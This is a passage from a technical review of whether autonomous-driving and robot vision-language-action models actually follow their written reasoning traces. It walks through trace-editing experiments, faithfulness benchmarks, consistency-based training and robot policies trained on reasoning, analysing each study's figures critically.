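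The result does raise a doubt about how models learn to handle such scenes. If past motion predicts the right path in almost every training clip, fine-tuning does little to make a model connect its path to the images or the trace. The model might then describe the scooter correctly and still drive into it. Li, Tian and colleagues also observed in *Drive-R1* that driving models rely on past motion without really understanding the images.

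Song and colleagues suggest correcting this by training the model on mismatched images and text. They would pair the images from one scene with the text inputs from another, chosen so that the path that went with the text would be unsafe in the scene shown, and penalise the model for planning anything close to that path. They have not yet tested the idea.

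## Editing a driving model's reasoning to see whether its path changes

Song and colleagues propose that a model's reasoning is only a by-product. Researchers can test this by replacing the reasoning trace while keeping the model and the scene the same, then measuring how far the planned path moves. Manalu and colleagues did this with four driving models and found that in some, the path depended on the content of the trace, while in others it depended mainly on whether there was any text at all.

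### Replacing the trace

The test starts with an ordinary run, in which the model writes a trace and then plans a path. The researchers run the model again with the same images, past motion and random seed, but insert an edited trace in place of the model's own. They used five edits:

| Edit | What replaces the original | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | – |
| Filler | The same number of meaningless tokens | Rows of full stops |
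| Mistake | A language model's rewrite with a different decision | Nudging left past a truck on the right becomes nudging right past a truck on the left |
| Negation | A template that reverses the decision | Stopping for a pedestrian becomes driving on because the way is clear |
| Swap | The decision from another scene | Slowing for speed bumps becomes accelerating to keep up with the car ahead |

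Any change of wording can move the path a little, even if the meaning stays the same. To correct for this, the researchers also insert a paraphrase of the original trace and subtract its effect. Let D be the average distance between two planned paths. For each scene:

effect = D(path after edit, original path) − D(path after paraphrase, original path)

D is calculated like ADE, but both paths come from the same model, so it measures how much the plan changed, not whether it got better or worse. For comparison, the researchers also blank the camera images and measure how far that moves the path.

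Suppose that Alpamayo 1.5 plans to nudge left past a truck. To use invented figures, the mistake edit moves its path by an average of 0.80 metres, and a paraphrase moves it by 0.16 metres. The difference of 0.64 metres is the effect of the changed meaning, and it matches the model's actual average for this edit. Blanking the cameras moves the model's path by 3.28 metres on average, so the changed meaning has about 20% of the camera effect.

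### Results for four models

The researchers used 799 scenes from DriveLM, which adds questions and answers to nuScenes recordings, and 349 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. The table gives each edit's average effect as a percentage of the camera effect.

| Model | Scenes | Deletion | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
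| AutoVLA | PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 1.4% |
| ORION | DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | −0.7% | 4.4% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% |

AutoVLA's path changes most when the reasoning trace is missing or meaningless. Replacing the decision in the trace with one from another scene has much less effect. The pattern is the same on both datasets, so it probably doesn't depend on which scenes were chosen. ORION, a model that answers several rounds of questions about the scene before it plans, behaves similarly. Its planner receives a summary of the language model's internal state instead of the text, which may be why the exact wording matters so little.

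Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. All three edits that change the decision move its path, by 14% to 19% of the camera effect, while filler has little effect. Alpamayo-R1 has the same architecture, but only the mistake edit strongly changes its path. According to Manalu and colleagues, the two released models differ only in the reinforcement learning that Alpamayo 1.5 later received. That training may have made the path depend more on the text, although comparing one pair of models can't establish this.

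A study in the CARLA simulator supports the contrast between the models. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) reports that the study, a benchmark called VLADriveBench, also edited reasoning traces and found that they shaped Alpamayo 1.5's actions but not ORION's.

Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning trace moved its path only 0.005 metres more than paraphrasing the trace did. An edited trace can change this model's plan, but its own trace seems to add little to what the model would do anyway. This may be because the trace usually states the manoeuvre that the images and past motion already suggest, so deleting it changes little while contradicting it changes a lot. If so, the effect of edited traces on the path does not show that writing a trace improves the driving.

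### How far should the path move?

Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are only weakly coupled, because even the largest effect of editing Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning is a fifth of the effect of blanking its camera images. But this is a rough comparison. Blanking the images removes the model's view of the road and also gives it a kind of input that probably wasn't in its training data. The resulting change in the path doesn't indicate how far the path should move if the model follows a new reason completely.

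Reversing a nudge should change the path only slightly. Suppose the original path shifts half a metre to the left over four seconds and then holds that position, and the edited trace calls for the same shift to the right. If the new path fully follows the edit, the two paths end up one metre apart, and the average distance between them over 6.4 seconds is 0.69 metres. That is 21% of the camera effect, about the same as Alpamayo 1.5's measured average.

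The expected change is much larger for a stop. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second was going to brake at 3 metres per second squared, and the trace is edited to say it should drive on, a model that follows the edit would produce a path about 18 metres from the original on average. That is more than five times the camera effect. A result of 20% could therefore mean that the model followed the edit almost completely for a nudge but hardly at all for a stop.

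The average can also hide differences between scenes. If Alpamayo 1.5 followed an edit like the stop example in 3.5% of scenes and did not change its path in the rest, the average effect would be 0.64 metres (0.035 × 18.2). Reasoning might matter most in those few scenes. Manalu and colleagues report only averages, so their results cannot distinguish a large change in a few scenes from a small shift in every scene. The share of scenes in which the path switches to the edited manoeuvre would be more informative.

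Ignoring an edit can also be the right response. The negation edit replaces a reason to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the way is clear, but the pedestrian is still visible in the images, so a model that stops anyway is driving safely. Because many of the edits contradict the images, the test may understate how much a model relies on its trace when the trace and the images agree.

### Stated direction and planned direction

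In a second experiment, Manalu and colleagues left the traces unedited. They took scenes in which the model's trace contained a clear decision to move left or right and checked which side the planned path ended on.

| Model | Scenes | Path ended on the stated side | Rate | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA | PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% | – |
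| Alpamayo 1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% | 0.01 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% | 0.27 m |

This ranking reverses the one from the editing test. AutoVLA's stated direction matches its path, but editing its stated decision has little effect on the path. This could happen if the trace and the path both follow from something else, such as the driving instruction AutoVLA receives. The Alpamayo models respond more to edited decisions, but their stated direction predicts the endpoint no better than chance.

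The endpoint is a poor measure of small manoeuvres, however. It is measured relative to the car's initial heading, not the lane, so an ordinary curve can look like a lane change, as Yu and colleagues point out. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 89 metres in 6.4 seconds. On a gentle left-hand curve with a radius of 1,000 metres, it ends up about 4 metres to the left (89² / 2,000). If the model nudges half a metre to the right within its lane, the endpoint is still 3.5 metres to the left, so the test counts a mismatch.

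This problem probably affects Alpamayo more than AutoVLA. AutoVLA's endpoints are typically 7 metres apart, which suggests that many of its stated directions are turns at junctions, which are easy to detect. Many of Alpamayo's may be nudges within a lane. Left and right curves should cancel out over enough scenes, so the gap of 0.01 metres is still some evidence that Alpamayo 1.5's path doesn't follow its stated direction. But 155 scenes may be too few to detect half-metre nudges among curves of several metres.

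People who judged the paths in context found better agreement between reasoning and path. Yu and colleagues collected 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5 in reconstructed drives and first checked whether each reasoning trace was true to the scene, safe and coherent. A third failed, mostly because they described something the images did not support. Only 16 of the 42 traces that proposed a lane change passed. The path carried out the stated manoeuvre in 74 of the 100 traces that passed. This sample includes easier manoeuvres, such as keeping the lane or following the car ahead, so 74% is not directly comparable with 46%.

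People judged paths unsafe more often when they didn't match the reasoning trace (7 of 26) than when they did (2 of 74). A check for mismatches could catch some dangerous plans, whether or not the trace caused the path. Four language models detected mismatches with F1 scores of 0.56 to 0.62 when given raw coordinates, and 0.65 to 0.82 when given information about the lane's shape. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.

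### Removing objects and adding hazards

Another way to test a stated reason is to change the scene. If a model slows for a pedestrian, removing the pedestrian should change both its trace and its path. Manalu and colleagues erased the object that each model's trace named as its reason, along with visible effects such as shadows and reflections. They erased 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. The models then wrote new traces and planned new paths from the edited images.

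The new traces consistently stopped mentioning the missing object, which is good evidence that the reasons depend on what the cameras show. But the paths did not always follow the new reasons. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 had planned to nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of the lane. Without the truck, its trace changed to nudging left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but its path stayed almost the same.

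The researchers compared the traces and paths by hand but don't report how often such disagreements occurred. The models also kept the original record of the car's motion. If the human driver had already started moving right to avoid the truck, that record would still have made a path to the right more likely after the truck was removed.

Foutter and colleagues edited the scene rather than the reasoning, which is more relevant to rare situations. They used Gemini to paint hazards such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle or a falling cyclist into 66 scenes from Germany, and to judge whether each model's reasoning trace and path responded appropriately. Alpamayo 1.5's trace responded appropriately in 16.9% of cases and its path in 15.4%. Both did so, and were consistent with each other, in 4.6%.

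These percentages correspond to about 11, 10 and 3 scenes. If the two kinds of response were unrelated, both would occur in about two scenes by chance, so three is little evidence of a connection. In one scene, the model generated a trace in which the car would yield to a cyclist, but a path in which the car steered without slowing down.

The low rates suggest that the models' more basic problem is failing to respond to the hazard at all. Reasoning can't help with a fire the model doesn't recognise. But none of the models had trained on AI-generated images, and Foutter and colleagues treat the results as a rough indication, not a measure of driving ability. The same family of AI models also generated the hazards and graded the responses.

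### Causal questions in *CausalDriveBench*

*CausalDriveBench* tests whether models can identify which parts of a scene matter. It sorts the visible objects in 850 nuScenes scenes into three groups. For a car driving through a junction, a green light is active, because it affects what the car does now. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is dormant, because the car would brake if the pedestrian stepped out. A parked car off to the side is a distractor. The researchers used these labels to produce 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red.

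The test covered ten driving models and three general-purpose ones. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model from the family that Alpamayo is built on, scored highest at 70.6%. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9% and SimLingo scored 34.0%, both below the 45.8% that guessing would give.

In four pairs of models with related backbones, the driving model scored between 2 and 34 points lower than the general one. Further training on driving may erode general knowledge or make it harder to use, which would weaken the argument that a driving model can use that knowledge in rare situations. Some of the gap may come from formatting, though, because the benchmark marks an answer wrong if its software can't interpret it. Scores well below chance suggest that some models had trouble with the question format.

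Across the 13 models, answer accuracy had almost no correlation with path error (−0.1). With so few models, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate link in either direction remains possible. Some of the models also have a dedicated network for paths while others write the coordinates as text, so comparing them reveals little about whether reasoning affects the path within any one model.

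Foutter and colleagues used 200 samples to compare an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning. Its paths often became more accurate even when a human annotator judged that the reasoning had stayed the same or got worse, so the gains must have come at least partly from something other than better explanations.

*CausalDriveBench* also tests how well models plan for an altered scene described in words, comparing their plans with 1,000 reference paths. Alpamayo 1.5 left its path essentially unchanged in 34% of these tests and adjusted it well in 16.8%. The driving model WiseAD did best, adjusting its path well in 48.7%. As in the editing test, the images still showed the original scene, so a model that relied more on the images than the text would do badly.

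The benchmark's description of reasoning as "ornamental" is based largely on a test of one scene, in which the car accelerates through a green light. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning trace with five others, which called for caution, an emergency stop, faster acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. Alpamayo 1.5's path stayed the same each time. OpenREAD, another driving model, responded only when the researchers also hid the camera images.

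A model can respond moderately to its reasoning text on average and still ignore it in a particular scene, so this result is compatible with the 14% to 19% effects that Manalu and colleagues measured. An open junction with a green light gives the model strong visual reasons to continue. In the yellow-arrow scene described at the start of this report, the same model did slow down when researchers corrected its trace.

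It is harder to explain why the inserted traces did not change Alpamayo 1.5's path even when the researchers hid both the images and the past motion, which left the text as the main source of information about the scene. Perhaps the model ignores text in that unfamiliar condition, or the inserted text never reached the action expert. Manalu and colleagues checked their own method by inserting the model's original trace and planning again, which makes their result more convincing.

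### Alpamayo-R1 with noise and fog

The most striking number in favour of a link between the model's reasoning and its path comes from *Lost in Fog*, by two NVIDIA researchers (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026). They ran the released 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 driving scenes, then repeated each scene once with each of eight disturbances to the camera images: four levels of noise, two of fog, a darker image and a brighter one. They compared each disturbed run with the clean one.

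| Trace after the disturbance | Runs | Average path deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 10,525 | 4.13 m |
| Changed | 5,443 | 21.82 m |

When the trace changed, the path moved 5.3 times as far. The deviations themselves are smaller than they look, because they combine all 64 waypoints of a path. If dᵢ is the distance between the clean and disturbed paths at waypoint i, then:

deviation = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²)

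If every waypoint moves by the same distance d, the deviation is 8d, so the two averages correspond to typical shifts of about 2.7 and 0.5 metres per waypoint. The researchers say a deviation above 5 metres is enough for a car to leave its lane, but a 5-metre deviation is a shift of only about 0.6 metres per waypoint.

The ratio of 5.3 shows only a correlation because the researchers changed the images and never the trace on its own. If fog hides the car ahead, the model's internal representation of the scene lacks that car. Its trace may then change from keeping a safe distance to continuing on a clear road, and its path may speed up. Both changes come from the missing car, and they would occur together even if the path did not depend on the text. Priyadershi and Frtunikj note that the text and the path may draw on the same internal representations.

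Differences between scenes can produce the same pattern. A slight disturbance can change both the trace and the path in an ambiguous scene, where the model is close to choosing a different manoeuvre, but changes neither in a simple scene. This fits the finding that the ratio was largest for the mildest disturbances, at 13.5 for light fog, and smallest for the heaviest noise, at 2.7. Heavy noise moved the paths considerably even when the trace stayed the same.

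Some of the extra movement may also come from random noise in the action expert rather than from the new reasons. The expert starts each path from random numbers. The researchers reset the random seed before each run, but a trace with a different number of tokens could use up a different amount of the random sequence and so give the expert a different starting point. This might help explain why paths often moved without becoming much less accurate. For example, darkening the images changed 39% of the traces but raised the average error by only 0.05 metres.

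In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) garbled the written instructions given to Alpamayo models and found that changes in the reasoning correlated only weakly with changes in the path. A strong correlation under fog may therefore reflect fog's effect on both outputs more than a general link between them.

Researchers could test whether the reasoning trace affects the path by inserting the trace from the clean run into the foggy one and keeping the expert's random starting point the same. If the path moved back towards the clean one, the text would have caused part of the change in the path.

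Priyadershi and Frtunikj also tested more directly whether reasoning helps by comparing the same model with and without its trace, which they suppressed by limiting the text to a single token. Writing the trace reduced the average error by 11.8%, from 2.33 to 2.06 metres. The error fell most for lane changes, by 0.91 metres, and least for keeping the lane. We would expect this pattern if reasoning helps with harder decisions.

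Some of this gain may only reflect Alpamayo-R1's limited training in planning without a trace. The researchers suggest replacing the trace with meaningless tokens of the same length as a further control. Seo and Joa's open-loop test of Alpamayo 1.5 gave contrary evidence. The trace also helped no more with unusual images, reducing the error by 0.30 metres both with clean images and under the heaviest noise.

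## Training driving models so that their actions follow their reasons

If a model's stated reasons are better than its driving, training it to act on them should help. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* offers some evidence for this from rare scenes such as accidents, road closures and construction zones. When a model's reasoning and its planned path implied different actions, the researchers used simple equations of motion to turn the stated action into a new path. This path usually scored better than the model's own. Part of the improvement may come from the equations themselves, because they always give a drivable path and several of the models are general-purpose, with no special training in planning.

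But a model can also plan well without acting on its reasoning trace. Alpamayo 2 had the best planning score of the ten reasoning models, yet its path carried out every stated action in only 14% of scenes. Cosmos-Reason2's path did so in 50% of scenes, but it planned much worse. In the published figures for all ten models, the correlation between how often a model's path carried out its stated actions and its planning score is only about 0.2. The models differ in many other ways, so a better test is to make one model follow its trace more closely and see whether its driving improves.

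### Labels written without the future path

Most training traces, including those for Poutine, DriveMind and nuReasoning, come from a model that knows what the driver did next. Such a model can work backwards from the driver's path to a reason that the scene does not support. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens.

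They chose 100 scenes in which the driver braked hard, stopped or turned sharply, and had one large model write two reasoning traces for each scene. The two prompts were identical, except that one included the driver's path over the next five seconds as ten waypoints. Two people then judged the traces without knowing which prompt had produced them.

| Future path | Traces with a severe hallucination | Preferred in paired comparisons |
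|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 29% | 60.5% |
| Shown | 50% | 24.0% |

A severe hallucination is an invented object, event or traffic control that matters to the decision. One trace, for example, included a mandatory-turn sign that did not exist. The 21-point difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Even with the future hidden, more than a quarter of the traces contained a severe hallucination.

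Hiding the future from the labelling model can also create mismatched training examples. If the model decides to stop where the driver carried on, the example pairs a reason to stop with a path that continues. Huang and colleagues did not train a driving model on each set of labels, so their study doesn't show whether the more truthful labels lead to better driving.

Their own training method avoids the mismatch by turning planning into a multiple-choice question. The model picks one of six paths, one of which approximates the driver's. In the deferred version, it first commits to a decision in words and only then sees the six paths. In the comparison version, it sees them from the start. Reinforcement learning rewards the right choice, and a further version also scores the reasoning against a list of criteria for that scene:

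reward = (1 if the choice is right, otherwise 0) × (weighted share of criteria met)

The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model on 500 hard scenes, where guessing would score 16.7%. A larger language model graded the reasoning from 0 to 1.

| Reward in training | Six paths during reasoning | Right choices | Reasoning grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Visible | 28.1% | – |
| No training | Hidden | 56.6% | 0.431 |
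| Right choice | Visible | 61.1% | 0.428 |
| Right choice | Hidden | 76.4% | 0.442 |
| Right choice and reasoning | Hidden | 77.9% | 0.658 |

After training, the model that saw the paths only after it had decided scored 15 points higher than the model that saw them from the start. Some of this gap may come from the first model answering in two steps and the second in one. Rewarding the reasoning raised its grade by half but raised the share of right choices by only 1.5 points, which is within the noise for 500 scenes. In a smaller model, the same reward raised the share of right choices by 3.2 points, while the reasoning grade rose only from 0.805 to 0.822.

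Imitating good reasons was not enough either. When the 8-billion-parameter model learned only to copy a larger model's written plans, its reasoning grade reached 0.925, but it chose the right path in only 68.2% of scenes. Adding examples of matching a plan to a path raised that share to 84.1% and barely changed the grade. The larger model that wrote these examples also graded the reasoning, which may have inflated both grades.

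The full method also raised the share of correct choices on 500 scenes from nuScenes, which was not in the training data, from 39.6% to 49.5%. Huang and colleagues give no nuScenes result for a model trained with the paths visible, so the gain may not come from hiding the paths. Choosing among six given paths is also easier than planning one, and the test is open-loop.

### Traces from a rule-based planner

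A rule-based planner is a program that chooses a path by explicit steps, so its internal record contains the actual reasons for the choice. For *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran three such planners in simulation and recorded which safety rules were active, which manoeuvres each planner considered and rejected, and which it selected. Software turned each record into a four-part text covering the scene, the constraint, the candidate manoeuvres and the decision.

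They then trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on the same paths, some with this text and some without it. ADE is the average displacement error over three seconds, and the miss rate is the share of paths whose error exceeds a set limit.

| Text in training and at run time | ADE, 3 cameras | Miss rate, 3 cameras | ADE, 8 cameras | Miss rate, 8 cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 m | 8.30% | 0.54 m | 10.13% |
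| Concise | 0.28 m | 6.90% | 0.27 m | 6.50% |
| Detailed | 0.26 m | 6.40% | 0.26 m | 5.99% |

These gains are large, and most of them come with the concise version. SimLingo's commentary also came from the program that drove the car, yet it made no measurable difference. The results may differ partly because Gao and colleagues score each path against the planner's own path. A trace that spells out the planner's rules helps a model predict what the planner will do, but it may not make the car drive more safely. The tests are open-loop, and although the data cover 59 types of scenario, the main results do not report the rare ones separately.

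Gao and colleagues describe the traces as tied to the action "by construction". This is true of the labels, but the trained model could still produce actions that don't depend on its trace. They did not test this by editing the model's traces or by running the trained model without them.

A model trained on faithful labels also learns the planner's weaknesses. IDM-MOBIL, one of the three planners, can follow other cars and change lanes but performs poorly at many junctions. A model trained only on its paths and detailed traces had an error of 3.60 metres with three cameras, even though those traces recorded the planner's real reasons just as accurately.

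### Rewarding consistent reasoning

Foutter and colleagues tried to improve faithfulness with reinforcement learning. Their model writes a scene description, a justification and a meta-action, and then outputs a path. They check five links:

- The scene description matches the camera image.
- The justification fits the scene.
- The meta-action follows from the justification.
- The path carries out the meta-action.
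- The path does what the justification describes.

A trace counts as consistent only if all five conditions hold. This test is stricter than Alpamayo-R1's consistency reward, which checked only whether the path matched the stated manoeuvre. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that even the stricter test can't establish faithfulness.

Gemini judged the links in 40,000 examples. In a check on 100 of them, it agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link. A smaller model called Pinocchio then learned to reproduce Gemini's judgements. If c₁ to c₅ are the probabilities it assigns to the five links being consistent, the reward is, apart from a term for correct formatting:

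reward = −ADE + log c₁ + log c₂ + log c₃ + log c₄ + log c₅

A link with a probability of 0.37 therefore costs as much as a metre of path error.

Foutter and colleagues compared this reward with several others, starting each time from the same fine-tuned model. All the training scenes were from the United States, so the roughly 20,000 German test scenes show a country the model wasn't trained on, but most of them show ordinary traffic.

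| Main reward | ADE, US | ADE, Germany | All five links consistent, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 5.48 m | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Accurate path | 3.75 m | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Trace that predicts the recorded path | 5.32 m | 5.55 m | 25.0% |
| Trace that agrees with the label | 3.80 m | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Accurate path and Pinocchio's five links | 3.86 m | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Rewarding accurate paths cut the error in Germany by about a third and also made the reasoning traces more consistent with the model's actions, even though consistency was not rewarded. Adding Pinocchio raised consistency by another 18 points but made the paths less accurate, by 3.0% in the United States and 3.7% in Germany. If consistent reasoning helped the model cope with unfamiliar roads, the loss should have been smaller in Germany.

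The gain in consistency is also somewhat circular, because Gemini both supplied the judgements that trained Pinocchio and graded the results. Gemini also wrote the original training traces, using camera images with the driver's future path drawn on them, and was instructed not to mention the path in the scene description or justification. This practice increased hallucinations in Huang and colleagues' study, and it may be one reason why only 48% of the fine-tuned model's scene descriptions matched the image in the German test.

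Foutter and colleagues expected the benefit to appear in rare situations and tested this with the 66 painted hazards described in the previous section. The table converts their percentages into numbers of scenes.

| Model | Trace responds to the hazard | Path responds | Both respond and agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for accurate paths | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Rewarded for agreeing with the label | 6 | 14 | 3 |
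| Rewarded with Pinocchio | 12 | 21 | 5 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 | 10 | 3 |

Pinocchio reportedly made the model 1.6 times as responsive as Alpamayo 1.5, but this figure compares five scenes with three, and chance alone would give about four (12 × 21 / 66). The increase from 16 to 21 appropriate paths is more promising, but it is only about one standard error. In 16 of those 21 scenes, Gemini did not find a matching response in the trace, so even a real improvement in the paths may not have come from the written reasons.

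### A model that criticises its own plan

Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual VLA*, have the model reason about a plan it has already drafted. Their model, which resembles Alpamayo-R1, first writes meta-actions for the next 6.4 seconds, such as accelerating for three seconds and then keeping its speed. It can plan a path from these directly, or it can write a short critique and revise them first. In an example on the project page, *Counterfactual VLA* (2026), the model initially plans to accelerate towards a roundabout while a pedestrian is crossing. In its critique, it identifies the risk of a collision, and it revises the plan to slow down and wait.

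To find training examples, the researchers ran an earlier version of the model twice on each scene, once with its own meta-actions and once with those extracted from the driver's recorded path. They kept scenes where the recorded meta-actions gave a better path and the model's own path was off by more than half a metre, because the main problem in these scenes was the choice of manoeuvre. A larger model then explained what was wrong with the model's own meta-actions. The labelling prompt in the supplement to *Counterfactual VLA* (2026) includes the driver's meta-actions and tells the larger model not to hint at them in its critique. These labels are therefore also written with knowledge of the outcome.

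The table separates the effects of the extra training and the critiques. None of these versions received route information.

| Version | Writes a critique | Error of the best of six paths | Average error of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | Never | 0.841 m | 1.622 m |
| Retrained on the selected scenes without critiques | Never | 0.791 m | 1.504 m |
| Trained with critiques | Never | 0.790 m | 1.489 m |
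| Trained with critiques | When it chooses (15% of cases) | 0.765 m | 1.561 m |
| Trained with critiques | Always | 0.932 m | 2.114 m |

Peng and colleagues report an improvement of up to 17.6% over a model without meta-actions. But compared with the earlier model in the table, the best path's error fell by 0.076 metres, and two-thirds of this came from retraining on the selected scenes without any critiques. Learning from critiques added almost nothing when the model didn't write them, whereas in Poutine the benefit came from training on traces.

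Writing critiques at run time provided the remaining third of the improvement, but only for the best of the six paths. The average error of the six rose by about 5%, so the critiques may have made the proposals more varied without making a typical one better. Predicted collisions fell from 2.24% with the earlier model to 1.91%. Peng and colleagues don't report collisions for the versions in the second and third rows, so this drop could also come from the extra training.

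They also report that the model writes critiques more often, and improves more, in harder scenes such as turns and lane changes. They measure difficulty by path error. If they used the earlier model's error, some of the larger improvement could be regression to the mean, because scenes in which that model did badly by chance would tend to improve anyway. The test scenes come from the same collection as the training data, so they don't test how the model handles unfamiliar situations.

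The last row of the table is the best evidence that this model acts on what it writes. Forcing it to write a critique every time made its meta-actions less like the driver's and its paths worse than the earlier model's. It was trained on critiques of flawed drafts, so it probably finds fault with sound plans too. In one failure from the supplement, the model correctly planned to stay in its lane, but then wrote in its critique that the left lane looked less congested. Its revised path moved into that lane, while the human driver continued straight.

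## Robot policies that learn from reasoning but run without it

The driving models Poutine and nuVLA improved when they trained on reasoning traces, but not when they wrote traces at run time. This distinction matters more for robot arms, whose traces are longer and slower to write. On short tasks with direct instructions, robot policies mostly do as well without writing a trace. Writing one at run time helps more often on tasks with several steps, unfamiliar objects or indirect instructions, though the evidence for indirect instructions is weaker.

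### Embodied Chain-of-Thought

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a policy to generate about 350 tokens before each action, whereas a plain policy generates only the 7 that encode the action. The traces of this Embodied Chain-of-Thought (ECoT) policy contain the plan, subtask, movement and object boxes shown in the earlier corn example, plus a rephrased instruction and the gripper's position in the image. The box and gripper coordinates are meant to make the policy attend closely to the scene as well as plan.

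Software produced the training traces from Bridge V2, a public collection of about 60,000 demonstrations. Object detectors supplied the boxes, and the movement labels came from the robot's recorded motion over the next four time steps. Google's Gemini 1.0 then wrote the plan and explained each subtask and movement. As with Poutine's labels, the model that wrote the reasons had access to what happened next.

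The baseline was OpenVLA, a policy with the same 7-billion-parameter design, trained on the same demonstrations without traces. A third policy generated only the plan and subtasks. Each policy made 314 attempts on a real arm. Full traces raised the success rate from 44% to 66% from a familiar camera angle, and from 30% to 64% from an unfamiliar one. The policy that generated only the plan and subtasks reached 48% from both angles.

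The table groups the tasks by what was unfamiliar about them. Each figure is the average success rate across the group's tasks and both camera angles.

| Kind of task | No trace | Plan and subtasks only | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, such as putting a carrot on a plate | 73% | 64% | 79% |
| Spatial relations, such as the left or right container | 21% | 47% | 54% |
| Unfamiliar objects | 24% | 43% | 58% |
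| Unfamiliar instructions, such as "put the edible object in the bowl" | 21% | 34% | 75% |

The gain is about 5 points on familiar tasks and more than 50 on unfamiliar instructions. We would expect this if reasoning breaks an unusual request into ordinary steps. There are exceptions, such as putting a mushroom in a tall cup from the familiar angle, where the full trace lowered success from 80% to 30%.

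The text also influenced what the arm did. On some of the hardest tasks, where the policy succeeded 32% of the time, a person could interrupt once per attempt with advice such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the trace to match the advice, and the policy continued from it. Success rose by a reported 48%, more than OpenVLA gained from similar advice. But the person was adding information that the policy lacked, so this does not show that the policy's own traces help.

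To reduce the delay, Zawalski and colleagues let the policy keep its high-level reasoning for five steps before rewriting it. This made the policy 24% faster with no measurable loss of success (72%, against 63% when it rewrote the reasoning at every step), though the test had only 25 attempts. If a policy can act on reasoning that is several steps old, it may not need to write as much. The main experiment could not test this, because the ECoT policy both learned from reasoning traces and wrote them when it ran.

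### Training on traces without writing them

Some of the same researchers took up this question a year later. Chen and colleagues considered three explanations for the gain:

- **Better representations.** Learning to write about objects and movements teaches the network to notice what matters for the action.
- **An easier path through training.** A policy can first learn to turn a stated movement into motion, and later learn to get there from the image alone.
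- **More computation.** Extra tokens give the network more processing before it acts, whatever they contain.

They trained one version of a 1-billion-parameter policy to test each explanation, and ran every version on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated household tasks. They also made two harder variants of the tasks. The first put objects in new starting positions, and the second also added distracting objects. Each version made 4,500 attempts per variant.

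| Training | Writes a trace at run time | Standard | New positions | New positions and distractors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | No | 82.0% | 61.4% | 58.9% | 67.4% |
| Reads traces but does not learn to write them | No | 84.1% | 65.4% | 61.3% | 70.3% |
| Learns traces and actions from separate examples | No | 84.2% | 63.1% | 60.5% | 69.3% |
| Learns traces first, then actions | No | 87.1% | 67.6% | 63.9% | 72.8% |
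| Learns traces followed by actions, with reasoning dropout | No | 89.4% | 70.8% | 69.1% | 76.4% |
| Learns traces followed by actions | Yes | 90.8% | 70.8% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| Actions only, with 100 meaningless tokens | No | 79.5% | 58.3% | 54.0% | 63.9% |

The policy with reasoning dropout did as well without a trace as the standard reasoning policy did with one, so essentially all of the nine-point gain came from training. Reading traces during training added only about three points. Also learning to write them, the only difference between the second and fifth rows, added the other six. Learning to write traces in separate examples, where the action never follows a trace, helped little. Chen and colleagues suspect that the network then uses separate parts to write traces and to choose actions.

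Meaningless tokens made the policy worse, which is evidence against the third explanation. But they are an imperfect control because, unlike a real reasoning trace, a row of identical tokens stores no intermediate conclusions for the policy to read back.

The benefit of training on traces grew only slightly as the scenes became less familiar, from 7.4 points on the standard tasks to 10.2 with distractors. All the test instructions also appeared in training. LIBERO-90 has so few tasks that the plans and object names hardly vary, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the policy memorises them. A written trace can therefore add little on this benchmark.

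In *Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Mazzaglia, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a policy that has three modes. A word in the input sets whether the policy acts directly, thinks before acting, or follows reasoning that someone else supplies. During training, a quarter of the examples use the first mode, half the second and a quarter the third, so the policy practices acting directly, as it does with reasoning dropout.

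On nine simulated tasks of placing and stacking objects, the hybrid policy, acting directly, beat a plain policy whether training used 300 demonstrations or 3,000. It also generally beat a policy that always wrote a reasoning trace, and it ran three times as fast. On three of the more complex tasks, the hybrid policy did about equally well whether or not it reasoned before acting.

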